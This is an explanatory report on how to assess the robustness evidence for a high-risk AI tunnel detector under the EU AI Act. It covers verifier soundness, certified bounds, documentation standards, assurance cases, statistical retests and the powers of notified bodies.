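Most verifiers assume that a network calculates with exact numbers, but computers round nearly every result. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this difference can make a verifier's results wrong, and that a program can search for inputs that expose the error. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) proposes calculating the certificates with interval arithmetic, which returns a range that contains the correct result instead of a single rounded number.

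Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much rounding matters in practice, using a certifier that other researchers had formally proved correct for exact arithmetic. On three normally trained image classifiers, he found false certificates only at perturbation distances of at most about 0.000002. At the usual test distances of 0.141 to 0.3, his search found none for any test image.

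Murray then altered a classifier of handwritten digits so that rounding errors would affect its output. He added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelled the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but on a computer the huge numbers leave rounding errors that are large compared with the scores. The classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images. Murray found counterexamples for 24 of the certified images. After a similar change to a CIFAR-10 classifier, 7.9% of the certificates were false. The true numbers may be higher, because his search could have missed some failures.

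Rounding is probably a minor concern if the tunnel company trained the detector itself and did so honestly. It matters more if the company bought the model from a supplier, if an assessor has reason to distrust the company, or if the detector runs on cheap hardware. When Murray ran the normally trained classifiers with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers, he found failures at distances of up to about 0.009, thousands of times larger than before. If the company ships its detector on a small chip, the certificate has to cover that chip's arithmetic.

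To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores and issues a certificate only if the margin also covers that movement. This check rejected every certificate for which he had found a counterexample. It rejected few valid certificates except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before deployment recovered most of them.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. Ladner and colleagues counted the results in the 2026 competition that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one, fourth-placed NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had the most, with 955. Agate's developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug. The organisers include some problems with known answers to expose such faults, and they want tools eventually to produce proofs that other software can check.

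Some tools in the competition also return verdicts that are not proofs. SobolBox may report that a property holds after an extensive search finds no failures, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". NNV and n2v include methods that give only probabilistic guarantees. An assessor who receives a file marked "verified" should therefore check which method produced each verdict. It would also be worth running a second, independently written verifier on a sample of the tunnel detector's certified images.

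### The price in accuracy and computing time

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and a method certifies at a given radius. The table compares the 2019 smoothing results with the best 2026 results from LipNeXt.

| Source | Images | Radius | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
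| Cohen and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 57% | 37% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | ImageNet | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

The older smoothing result at radius 1 is higher than LipNeXt's, but each smoothing certificate has a small chance of being wrong, while LipNeXt's certificates are deterministic. Among deterministic methods based on Lipschitz constants, LipNeXt raised the best ImageNet result at radius 1 by about 8 percentage points.

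ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a detector that only has to decide whether a vehicle is present could do better. But losing ordinary accuracy is still a serious problem for the tunnel company. Its detector is allowed to miss at most 2% of stopped vehicles, and a certified version that missed 7% would be more dangerous in daily use, no matter how well it resisted attacks that may never happen.

The company's hypothetical 47% is also optimistic. In the competition's benchmark of networks trained for certification, the best certified accuracy on small ImageNet photographs was about 28%, with changes of only 1 level per value, whereas the company's threat model permits changes of up to 4 levels.

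Certification also takes time. Certifying one ImageNet image by smoothing took 110 seconds in 2019, or about 31 hours for 1,000 images. Branch and bound left 5% of the 60,000 tasks behind that benchmark undecided after 1,000 seconds each. The company would have to repeat the certification after every retraining.

### How large a network can be

In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples). This success rate cannot be generalized to all neural networks, because researchers propose the benchmarks and set the time limits with current tools in mind. A deliberately simple tool that combined a standard attack with linear bounds, but did no branching, produced only 544 proofs. Branching and other refinements therefore account for much of what verifiers can now prove.

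Vibecheck came second, solving 3,108 problems, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect results for it. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. If this becomes common, more providers will be able to get a verifier adapted to their own networks, and assessors will have to judge more tools they don't know.

The largest image classifier in the competition has 138 million parameters and takes about 150,000 input values, the number in a 224 by 224 colour image. It was used in only 18 problems, and many of the other networks have fewer than 4 million parameters. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of individual attention layers in the language model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, but does not certify the model as a whole.

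Much larger networks can be certified if their design makes certification easy. The largest LipNeXt model has about 2 billion parameters. Smoothing works on a network of any size because it only needs the outputs, but running a very large model on 100,000 copies of every test image may take too much computation. Whether the tunnel company can certify its detector therefore depends more on the network's design and the size of the permitted changes than on the number of parameters.

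### ISO/IEC 24029-2 and the best uses of formal proof

ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in August 2023, explains how to select, apply and manage formal methods for neural networks. It describes a process in which the provider models the system precisely, states the requirement mathematically, and then uses a formal method to look for a proof or a counterexample. The methods include solvers, which search for an input that breaks the requirement, and abstract interpretation, a family that includes bound propagation.

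The ISO/IEC standard organises its requirements around four properties. Stability, the main one for certificates, is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. Sensitivity concerns how much the output varies, relevance concerns which inputs influence it most, and reachability concerns whether a system can reach a given state. The standard also requires providers to describe the operating domain through clearly defined attributes.

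A provider can use ISO/IEC 24029-2 to plan its proofs and explain them to an assessor, but following the standard does not create a presumption of conformity under the Act. ISO/IEC prepared it with JTC 21. A catalogue entry for the European version, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, lists it as in development, but the last recorded step is from January 2023, so the entry may be out of date.

ISO/IEC distinguish local properties, which concern variations of one sample, from global properties, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties are much stronger evidence because they remove sampling error. They are practical mainly where each input has a clear meaning, as in the standard's example of aircraft collision avoidance.

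The 2026 competition includes such a system, ACAS Xu, which has 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The networks take five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and output one of five turn advisories. Researchers can state a requirement such as "in this range of distances, angles and speeds, never advise this turn" and prove it for every combination in the range. When the original researchers checked ten properties of this kind, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows about two minutes for each proof.

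Another benchmark covers networks that act as safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. The verifier must prove that safety conditions hold throughout a bounded range of states. These problems suit formal proof because they have few inputs and an exact requirement. The camera detector has many inputs, and its requirement can't be stated exactly because nobody can write down the set of all images that show a stopped vehicle. No verifier can therefore prove that the detector finds every stopped vehicle.

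The tunnel company can still use a global proof for a smaller part of its system. Suppose a second network decides when to raise the alarm, based on four numbers for each tracked vehicle: its speed, position, time standing still and the detector's confidence. The company could prove that this network raises the alarm for every vehicle that has stood still in a traffic lane for 10 seconds, whatever its exact position, as long as the detector's confidence is above a stated level. For that decision, the proof would be stronger evidence than any number of test clips. It would not cover vehicles that the camera software never tracked, so the company would still need the software's measured miss rate.

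## Arguments built on documentation

The tunnel company now has test results, attack reports and perhaps a few certificates. Under Article 11 of the Act, it must collect this evidence in technical documentation before the first sale and keep it up to date. The documentation must also demonstrate that the system complies. The reports alone do not demonstrate this, so someone has to explain why the results support that conclusion.

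### What Annex IV requires

Annex IV, in Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended Act, lists the minimum contents of the file. These items matter most for robustness:

| Point | Required content | Tunnel company's entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | The system version and its relation to earlier ones | The retrained detector and what changed |
| 2(b) | Key design choices, assumptions and trade-offs | Why the company rejected a certified but less accurate model |
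| 2(g) | Test procedures, main features of the test data, robustness metrics, test logs, and all test reports, dated and signed by the responsible persons | Results for clean lenses, wet lenses and attacks |
| 3 | Limits of performance and foreseeable sources of risk | No support for lenses with drops on more than 20% of the glass |
| 4 | Why the performance metrics suit the system | Why the company counts missed vehicles, not correct video clips |
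| 7 | Cited harmonised standards applied or, where there are none, the solutions adopted instead | EN 18286, and the company's own robustness tests |

Point 2(g) requires "all" test reports, which most naturally means that the company must include the wet-lens test its detector failed as well as a later one it passed. However, the Act does not define a test report, so a company might argue that an informal check during development does not count as one.

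Annex IV does not require a minimum sample size, a confidence bound or a pass mark. It requires a description of the test data, but not the footage itself. The company should keep the footage anyway, because nobody can repeat the test without it. The Commission may amend Annex IV in light of technical progress, so it could add such requirements later.

Point 7 requires a provider that has applied "no such harmonised standards" to describe its alternative solutions in detail. A provider that follows EN 18286, the cited standard on quality management, could argue that it has applied a harmonised standard and so does not have to describe its robustness measures. This argument should fail, because the documentation must demonstrate compliance with every requirement, and EN 18286 does not cover robustness.

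### Simpler paperwork for smaller firms

The 2026 amendment simplified the paperwork for smaller firms but did not lower the level of robustness they must show. Small and medium-sized enterprises, broadly those with fewer than 250 employees, could already provide the Annex IV information in simplified form. The amended Article 11, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. The European Union justifies the extension by saying that these companies face similar administrative burdens.

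A firm that chooses the simplified route must use a form that the Commission has to create. Notified bodies must accept that form but can still find the evidence in it inadequate.

The amendment also lets any small or medium-sized enterprise simplify parts of its quality management system, unless it has partner or linked enterprises, such as a parent company. Previously, only microenterprises could do so. Small mid-caps do not get this second concession, although the Act requires every quality system to be proportionate to the organisation's size. The Future of Life Institute explains that this simplification does not exempt firms from other duties, including those in Articles 9 to 15.

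A tunnel company with 40 employees may therefore write a shorter file than a large competitor, but it needs just as many wet-lens clips.

### Records of a process and results about behaviour

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) divides the ways of checking compliance into controls and tests. Controls are safeguards in the process, such as documentation, assigned responsibilities and quality procedures. Tests are empirical evaluations of how a system behaves. Under this division, a signed plan for testing wet lenses is a control, and measuring how much they raise the miss rate is a test.

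Their mapping breaks the Act's requirements down into 66 methods, of which 13 are tests. Robustness has a relatively large share, with five tests among its seven methods:

| Method | Type | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stress testing | Test | Whether the system has faced extreme loads or unusual cases |
| Drift detection | Test | Whether mechanisms exist to monitor changes in the data and evaluate their effects |
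| Chaos engineering | Test | Whether somebody has deliberately introduced faults |
| Fail-over architecture | Control | Whether backup components exist |
| Red teaming | Test | Whether adversarial testing takes place |
| Human fallback | Control | Whether a person can take over after a failure |
| Model calibration | Test | Whether confidence scores match performance |

Only the entry on calibration requires a measurable result, and it sets no tolerance. An assessor could tick the other four tests after confirming that the activity took place or the mechanism exists, even if the system performed badly. None of the seven entries would require the tunnel company to report how many more vehicles its detector misses when the lens is wet.

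The same problem appears in the mapping's worked example, a system that detects cyberattacks on Scania vehicles. The entries record that the developers tested the system with heavy simulated traffic and synthetic attacks, but not how well it performed. Buscemi and colleagues do not intend the mapping to be prescriptive, and they expect particular sectors to add their own metrics. The mapping is therefore useful for finding gaps in a file, but a completed mapping is not evidence of robustness.

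### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work. The public draft, CEN/CLC JTC 21's *prEN 18286* (2025), shows the approach, although the published standard may differ in detail. It requires a provider to:

- turn the Act's requirements, including robustness, into unambiguous and verifiable requirements for the system
- write reproducible test plans with "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures" for accepting results
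- keep written evidence of the results and conclusions
- link each version of the system to its own documentation
- justify any solution that does not come from a cited standard or common specification, with objective evidence that it meets each requirement

The last item closes the loophole in point 7 of Annex IV for any company that follows the draft. The second item fits well with a robustness claim that has a numerical limit, but the draft requires the provider to set limits and doesn't specify any.

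Suppose a competitor of the tunnel company decides that a wet lens may raise the miss rate by up to 15 percentage points. It tests 20 clips, measures a rise of 10 points, and signs and files the report. The draft requires tests to follow best practice, so an auditor could object that this one does not, but could not cite a sample size or limit in the draft that the competitor failed to meet.

The draft defines verification as confirming that a system meets its specified requirements, and validation as also confirming that those requirements are adequate for the intended purpose. The competitor's detector passes verification against the 15-point limit. It should fail validation, because that limit is far too lenient for a tunnel, but the competitor itself judges whether the limit is adequate.

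The draft's table of legal coverage confirms that the draft contributes little to a presumption of robustness. The table lists Article 17 on quality management (except the paragraph on proportionality), Article 72 on monitoring after sale, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires a provider to prepare the documentation and keep it current. It omits Article 15 and even the next sentence of Article 11(1), under which the documentation must demonstrate compliance.

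A quality system is still valuable because it makes test results more credible. Even an excellent result is almost worthless if the company cannot show which version of the detector it tested.

### The parts of an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top-level claim to subclaims and to the evidence for each. When the case is about safety, it is usually called a safety case. It provides the explanation that a collection of reports lacks. The Act does not require an assurance case, but preparing one is a practical way to meet the duty to demonstrate compliance.

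The international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2 describes the main parts of an assurance case: a claim about a property of the system, an argument for it, the evidence, and the assumptions behind the argument. The 2011 edition, replaced in 2022, requires these parts to be present and structured in a certain way but sets no requirements for the quality of their content. A provider could therefore follow the format and still present a bad argument.

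A good case also includes defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a step. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2015), in *Eliminative Argumentation*, distinguish three kinds:

- **Rebutting defeaters** are reasons why the claim may be false. For example, an operator's records may show many missed vehicles on rainy days.
- **Undermining defeaters** are reasons to distrust the evidence, such as wrong labels in the test footage.
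- **Undercutting defeaters** are reasons why the claim may not follow even from sound evidence. The detector may cope with simulated water but not with real water.

Many engineers draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. Claims appear as rectangles called goals, reasoning steps as parallelograms called strategies, and evidence as circles called solutions. Other symbols mark context, assumptions and justifications, and a small diamond marks a goal that still lacks support. The diagram makes missing support easier to see, but it does not establish that the inferences are valid.

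### The AMLAS method for machine learning

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at York adapted this approach to machine learning in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, known as AMLAS. For each of six stages, they describe the work to do, the records to keep and a GSN pattern for the argument.

| Stage | What the tunnel company would have to justify |
|---|---|
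| Scoping | What the detector must do for the whole alarm system to be safe |
| Safety requirements | The limits of 2% for missed vehicles and 3 points for a wet lens |
| Data management | The choice of footage, including motorcycles and wet lenses |
| Model learning | The choice of model and training method |
| Model verification | The results on data that the developers did not use |
| Model deployment | How the detector works with the real cameras, chip and alarms |

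AMLAS is more useful for robustness than a general quality system because it calls for explicit performance and robustness requirements and for evidence that the model meets them. It also connects the model to the hazards of the whole system. It does not set the company's limits, and following it does not bring a presumption of conformity.

### A short case for the wet lens

The company's first wet-lens test, on 400 pairs of clips, did not support its claim. Suppose it then tests the retrained detector on 1,000 new pairs, a number it fixed in advance. At 20% coverage, simulated drops raise the miss rate by 2.0 percentage points, with an upper confidence bound of 2.9, and the results at lower coverage also pass.

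The company also runs the side-by-side camera test with real water, using 40 staged stops in a closed tunnel. The detector finds all 40 vehicles through the dry lens and 39 through the wet one.

The top-level claim is that drops covering up to 20% of the glass raise the miss rate by at most 3 points in the declared conditions. The case assumes that operators clean the lenses as instructed and that the system raises a warning when coverage exceeds 20%. It then needs four subclaims:

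| Subclaim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The company tested the version it sells | Signed report and version record | The test computer calculated more precisely than the product's chip |
| The clips represent the declared tunnels | Sampling plan and list of cameras | Too few clips come from tunnel entrances |
| Simulated drops raise the miss rate by at most 3 points | 1,000 pairs, upper bound of 2.9 points | This was the company's second attempt |
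| Real drops do no more harm than simulated ones | 40 staged stops, one missed through the wet lens | The sample is small and comes from one tunnel |

The company can answer the first defeater by repeating the test on the chip, and the second by adding entrance clips to a new test. The third is harder to remove, because the second attempt raises the risk of passing by chance to up to about 10%.

The weakest inference is from simulated water to real water. With one miss in 40 stops, the true miss rate through a wet lens could be as high as 11% at 95% confidence, whereas the company's claims allow at most 5%. The 1,000 pairs of clips cannot resolve this uncertainty about real water because they all contain simulated water.

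More staged stops would help. If the stops were independent, 59 with no misses, or 93 with one, would support an upper limit of 5% on the miss rate. The company would have to stage them in several tunnels with different lighting. Until then, it could restrict its claim to simulated drops, but that claim alone would not show that the system is fit for a tunnel where lorries bring in spray.

An Annex IV file could contain all of this evidence without anyone noticing the gap. Writing the argument down makes it clear that the fourth subclaim needs its own evidence. This doesn't help if the company leaves the subclaim out or supports it with a sales brochure for the simulation software.

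### The Nimrod Review

The most prominent warning about such cases comes from military aviation. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the government's inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the fire most probably started when fuel touched a hot-air duct.

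BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod fleet for the Ministry of Defence in the years before the accident. Haddon-Cave found that it was full of errors and that competent work would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, the safety case became a paper exercise because many of those involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway.

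The tunnel company could easily make the same mistake. If its staff believe the detector is fine because it worked all winter, they will treat the wet-lens case as paperwork. They may then record "further work needed" beside the comparison with real water and sell the system anyway.

### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that the safety case format invites confirmation bias, because engineers who have to argue that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and may overlook signs of danger. Leveson wants them to try instead to show that the system is unsafe.

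This objection is convincing, but it also applies to other kinds of documentation. The tunnel company has the same interest in a favourable result when it completes a checklist, and a checklist gives an outsider less reasoning to dispute. The Haddon-Cave review proposed retaining safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having people who know the equipment write them.

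Another common reply is independent challenge. The Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent reviewer is not enough. The technology company QinetiQ had that role, but Haddon-Cave found that it supported BAE Systems' work without having read the reports. A reviewer needs access, time and a reason to find faults. The tunnel company could pay for the defeaters to be written by the specialist who designed its attacks, and let that person add them to the file without the development team's approval.

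Explicit defeaters come closest to what Leveson wants, because they make the search for faults part of the case. In eliminative argumentation, confidence grows as engineers rule out reasons for doubt. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) also asks engineers to record doubts and how they resolved them. The 2021 GSN standard lets engineers draw challenges in the diagram.

Listing defeaters can also become a formality. If the company lists nine trivial doubts and answers them all, the case will look thorough even though nobody has mentioned real water. The number of resolved defeaters is therefore a poor measure of confidence. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2017) examined 12 more elaborate methods and found that each could give implausible results.

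### Whether assurance cases improve judgement

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases lead to better decisions. Leveson complained that most publications on safety cases gave opinions or explained how to write them, without measuring whether they worked. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017) draws on more than 50 sources and interviews with nearly a dozen practitioners. It identifies seven claimed benefits and collects evidence for and against each. Such a review can show what experienced people believe, but it cannot measure how much a case improves their decisions.

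Studies of finished assurance cases show that the format does not prevent bad reasoning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, 2006) surveyed real safety arguments and found enough faulty reasoning to help classify it. This does not show that assurance cases are worse than other documents, because the same mistakes may be harder to find in a file that never states its argument.

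A better test would give two groups of assessors the same evidence about a system with a known fault, give only one group an assurance case as well, and compare how often each group finds the fault. It should also include sound systems, to check whether the assurance case makes assessors reject those too. Until such studies show a clear benefit, assessors should use an assurance case to find the steps that need checking and give no extra credit for having one.

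### What documents alone can establish

Good documents can establish some facts without further testing. Version records show which detector the company tested. The declared operating domain shows which tunnels the claim covers, and signatures show who took responsibility for each report. Design records show why the company chose a limit of 3 points and which alternatives it rejected, provided the company wrote them when it made the choice rather than after a crash.

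Documents can also undermine a claim. If the version number in the test report differs from the one on the product, the report does not support the sale of that product. If the company raised the limit from 2% to 3% the day after a failed test, it probably fitted the limit to the result.

Drawings and signatures cannot show how a detector behaves. A drawing with a second camera proves that the designers planned a backup, but not that the backup works when the first lens is wet. A signed test report can still rest on a small sample or unrealistic simulated water.

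Records from use also have limits. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but Article 19 lets the provider delete the logs under its control after as little as six months if that suits the system's purpose and no other law requires longer. An authority investigating two years of missed vehicles might therefore find every signed test report, which the provider must keep for ten years, but few logs. Even complete alarm logs would omit the vehicles the detector missed.

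## Judging the whole file

The tunnel company's file holds test results, attack reports and an argument that connects them. An assessor has to decide whether all this shows the system is robust enough to sell. The Act sets no order for the work, but some checks can make the others pointless, so doing those first saves time.

### The assessor's procedure

The assessor begins by comparing the software version and settings in each test report with those of the product. A matching version number is weak proof, because a developer can change a setting and forget to update the number. A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the software files, would reveal any difference.

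In the tunnel file, the 3 misses in 400 stopped vehicles come from the detector before the company retrained it, so they do not support the sale of the retrained version. But the retrained detector also processed the clean copies of the 1,000 clips in the later wet-lens test, so the assessor can ask how many vehicles it missed there. Up to 12 misses would support the 2% limit, if the events are independent.

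Matching claims to evidence takes longer. The assessor lists every performance claim in the instructions for use and the sales material, and writes the supporting result beside each one. Any claim without a supporting result must be newly tested or removed.

The assessor then checks that the company set its limits before it saw the results. A date typed on a test plan is weak evidence of this. The evidence is stronger if the company sent the plan to a tunnel operator before the test, or kept it in a system that records every change. The assessor also recalculates the confidence bounds from the raw counts and asks about abandoned and repeated tests.

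The assessor looks for untested hazards by comparing the risk analysis with the list of tests. The tunnel file has detailed results for water but none for dropped video frames, although missing frames could affect a detector that follows movement. Reading the file will not reveal every gap. A morning in a control room might have shown that operators mute the lens warning, which the company learned only from its red team.

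An assessor should repeat some tests, especially those that support the most important claims. Rerunning the same clips only checks whether the company recorded its results accurately, because the detector should miss the same vehicles as before. Testing the detector on new events shows whether the result holds beyond the company's sample.

### Comparing the kinds of evidence

Each kind of evidence supports a different claim, and most mistakes in reading a file come from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

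| Evidence | Question answered | Assumption relied on | What refutes it | Commonest misreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on held-out data | How often does the system fail in ordinary use? | The events are independent and typical of use | A fresh sample whose lower confidence bound is above the claimed limit | A low miss rate shows robustness to rare conditions |
| Test under changed conditions | How much performance does a named condition cost? | The simulated or staged condition affects the system as the real one does | A clearly larger drop in the real condition | A pass for water also covers soot or smoke |
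| Adversarial test | Can these attacks, with this effort, make the system fail? | The testers adapted the attacks to the system | A successful attack that the testers missed | The share of surviving inputs is a lower limit on robustness |
| Certified bound | Can any change within a stated set alter the output on this input? | The verifier is sound and covers the product's real arithmetic | A counterexample within the set | The proof covers new images or larger changes |
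| Documented argument | Why do the results support the claim? | The records are true and no step is missing | A reason for doubt that the provider cannot answer | A complete file means a robust system |

An assessor should not combine these results into an overall score. The detector's low miss rate on ordinary footage cannot make up for the 6 of 20 staged stops at which a printed pattern hid the van.

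### A retest that disagrees with the provider

Suppose the company had wanted to sell the original detector, citing its 3 misses in 400 as evidence. The assessor obtains footage of 100 other stopped vehicles, each filmed by a different camera in the declared conditions, and the detector misses 4 of them.

If the true miss rate were the reported 0.75%, 4 or more misses in 100 would occur only about 0.7% of the time. At a true rate of 2%, the claimed limit, they would occur about 14% of the time. The new result is therefore hard to reconcile with 0.75% but compatible with a rate near the limit.

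The figure of 0.7% overstates the conflict because it treats the reported miss rate as exact, when that rate is an estimate from 400 events. A fairer comparison pools the two samples, which together have 7 misses in 500 events. If both samples had the same true miss rate, at least 4 of the 7 misses would fall among the assessor's 100 events by chance about 3% of the time, which is still unusual enough to need an explanation.

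The two samples together give a miss rate of 1.4%, with an upper confidence bound of about 2.6%. Because that bound is above 2%, the assessor may conclude that the file no longer supports the company's claim of a miss rate of at most 2%. But the lower confidence bound from the 100 fresh events alone is about 1.4%, so the assessor can't conclude that the true rate is above 2%, let alone that the company falsified its test.

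Pooling is fair only if both samples come from the same software version and the same range of conditions. To check this, the assessor should ask for the sampling records and watch the footage of the missed vehicles. Suppose three of the four missed vehicles stood near a tunnel entrance, where daylight dazzles the camera, and the company's 400 events included hardly any tunnel entrances. Then neither the original sample nor the pooled rate represents the operating domain.

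The company could retrain the detector on footage from entrances. It could also exclude entrances from the operating domain, but its customers would then need another way to detect vehicles there. Either way, it would have to test the new claim on new events.

The provider might instead offer to keep filming until the pooled result improves. Another 155 events without a miss would lower the pooled upper bound on the miss rate to 2%. The assessor should refuse and require a new test whose size is fixed in advance. In a test of 1,000 events, the detector could miss up to 12 and still pass, and a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 80% of the time.

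A retest of 100 events is too small to show that a detector is good enough. If the true miss rate were 3%, the retest would produce 4 or more misses only about 35% of the time. It can also cast doubt on a good detector. At a true miss rate of 0.75%, there is a 17% chance of at least 2 misses, which would push the pooled bound above 2%. The assessor should therefore decide before the retest how to respond to each possible result.

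### The decision and its conditions

For each claim, the assessor records whether the evidence supports it, refutes it or leaves it open. A provider should not sell a system on the basis of a refuted or open claim. If a claim is refuted, the provider must change the system or the claim, but if it is open, more evidence may be enough.

The decision can include conditions, as long as somebody can check them. For the tunnel system, the assessor might require software that prevents operators from muting the lens warning, and instructions that state the 20% limit for water. A condition cannot replace missing evidence, so the assessor could not accept a promise to test dropped frames within six months of the first sale. The system has to meet Article 15 on the day the company sells it.

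The written reasons should also let another assessor reach the same decision or see where to disagree. A useful record names the result that most influenced the decision and the hazard that most worried the assessor, rather than stating only that the evidence was sufficient.

### What a notified body may demand

Annex VII of the Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, sets out the powers of a notified body. The body starts with the technical documentation. Where relevant, and only as far as the body's task requires, the provider must give it full access to the training, validation and testing data, remotely if appropriate. For a face recognition system, the body could then check whether the same people appear in the training and test photographs.

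The body may then require further evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, the body "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate". "Shall" makes this a duty, although "as appropriate" leaves the body some room for judgement.

The body can obtain the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request. Laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

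This restriction matters little when the body wants to count errors, because it can run the finished system to do so. It matters more for adversarial tests and certified bounds, which often need the model's parameters. A body that doubts a provider's claim about attackers with full access has a good argument that lesser means are insufficient. The body could also require the provider to have an outside specialist repeat the attacks, so that the provider would not have to hand over the model.

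If the system conforms, the body issues a certificate that identifies it and lists any conditions. If the training data fall short of the Act's requirements, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the body periodically audits the quality management system. It may also visit the premises where the provider develops and tests the system, and run additional tests on certified systems.

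Most of these powers also apply to AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, criticised the original Act for letting some of these assessments omit the provider's quality system. They warned that the Commission's draft amendment would instead let some assessments examine the quality system without testing the AI. The adopted text avoids both problems by applying the rules on quality systems as well as those on data, tests and model access.

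### Internal control and market surveillance

Under internal control, the tunnel company's own assessor has full access but may have little freedom to use it. No outsider examines the evidence before sale, and nobody has to run a second test if the first is unconvincing.

Jacobs and colleagues, who work at the German Accreditation Body, add that internal control requires only one check of the quality system, with no equivalent of the notified body's audits. They consider a one-time inspection inconclusive for systems that keep learning or whose behaviour is hard to predict. The tunnel detector doesn't learn in use, so the first concern doesn't apply, but its surroundings still change. Article 72 requires the company to monitor performance after sale, but no outsider routinely checks how well it does so.

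The company can copy parts of Annex VII voluntarily. It could appoint an assessor from outside the development team who has the power to stop the sale, and ask a tunnel operator to collect the footage for the retest. These steps would remove some of the easiest ways to favour the product, though the assessment would still not be independent.

Market surveillance authorities have strong powers, but they use them after a system is sold. Article 74 gives them full access to the documentation and data sets they need for their task. They can obtain the source code if checks based on the data and documents have proved insufficient and they need the code to assess conformity. The EU's general regulation on market surveillance, (EU) 2019/1020, also lets them acquire product samples and reverse-engineer them. If an authority finds under Article 79 that a risky system does not comply, it must order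 the company to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days.

However, an authority needs a reason to investigate, and a detector with poor robustness may miss vehicles for months before a crash or complaint draws attention to it. Some countries may also lack an authority that could act. According to the commentator Brinsa (2026) in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, the Commission's list of national contacts, last updated on 7 September, still showed several member states without a designated authority.

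### Pilots, sandboxes and testing facilities

The high-risk rules do not apply yet, so early examples are trials. Buscemi and colleagues applied their mapping to Scania's cyberattack detector to test the mapping, not to formally decide whether the detector conformed.

Going through the published entries as an assessor would shows how much work remained:

- **Version.** The stress test covered "baseline models", so the assessor would have to ask whether these match the version for sale.
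- **Evidence.** The entries on changing data and on backup are instructions. One tells the developers to watch for shifts in network traffic, and the other to provide a simpler, rule-based detector in case the main model fails.
- **Hazards.** The general mapping includes deliberate fault injection, but the Scania table has no entry for it. The data records are to mention limited coverage of rare timing attacks.

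Because the table also gives no test results, an assessor could neither confirm nor reject the robustness claims. This is not a judgment of Scania's system, which was still under analysis and whose developers may have unpublished results.

Regulatory sandboxes give providers earlier contact with an authority, which supervises them as they develop and test a system for a limited time under an agreed plan. EU member states have until 2 August 2027 to have at least one in operation. For the tunnel company, a sandbox would be a rare chance to have an outsider examine its tests before sale. Article 57 requires notified bodies and market surveillance authorities to take the resulting exit report positively into account, but the report is not a certificate, and an assessor still has to check which version of the system and which conditions it covers.

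Article 60 also allows providers to test high-risk systems in real conditions outside a sandbox for up to six months, extendable once by another six. A tunnel with 200 stops a year would produce about 100 in six months, so the company would need to test in several tunnels at once to get a useful sample. This would also give it more varied footage.

The EU also funds testing and experimentation facilities for AI in particular sectors. Buscemi and colleagues expect these facilities to play a growing part in sandboxes, and want them to use a shared mapping so that authorities elsewhere can interpret their results. A facility with a closed road could run wet-lens tests that a small company could not afford alone. The assessor would still have to decide what the measurements prove.

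### Capacity, competence and cost

It is unclear how many notified bodies had been designated under the Act by December 2026. Article 35 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of them. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some member states are behind in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. Guidelines on the competences and designation of assessment bodies are planned, according to a list on IPEX, a document exchange for EU parliaments.

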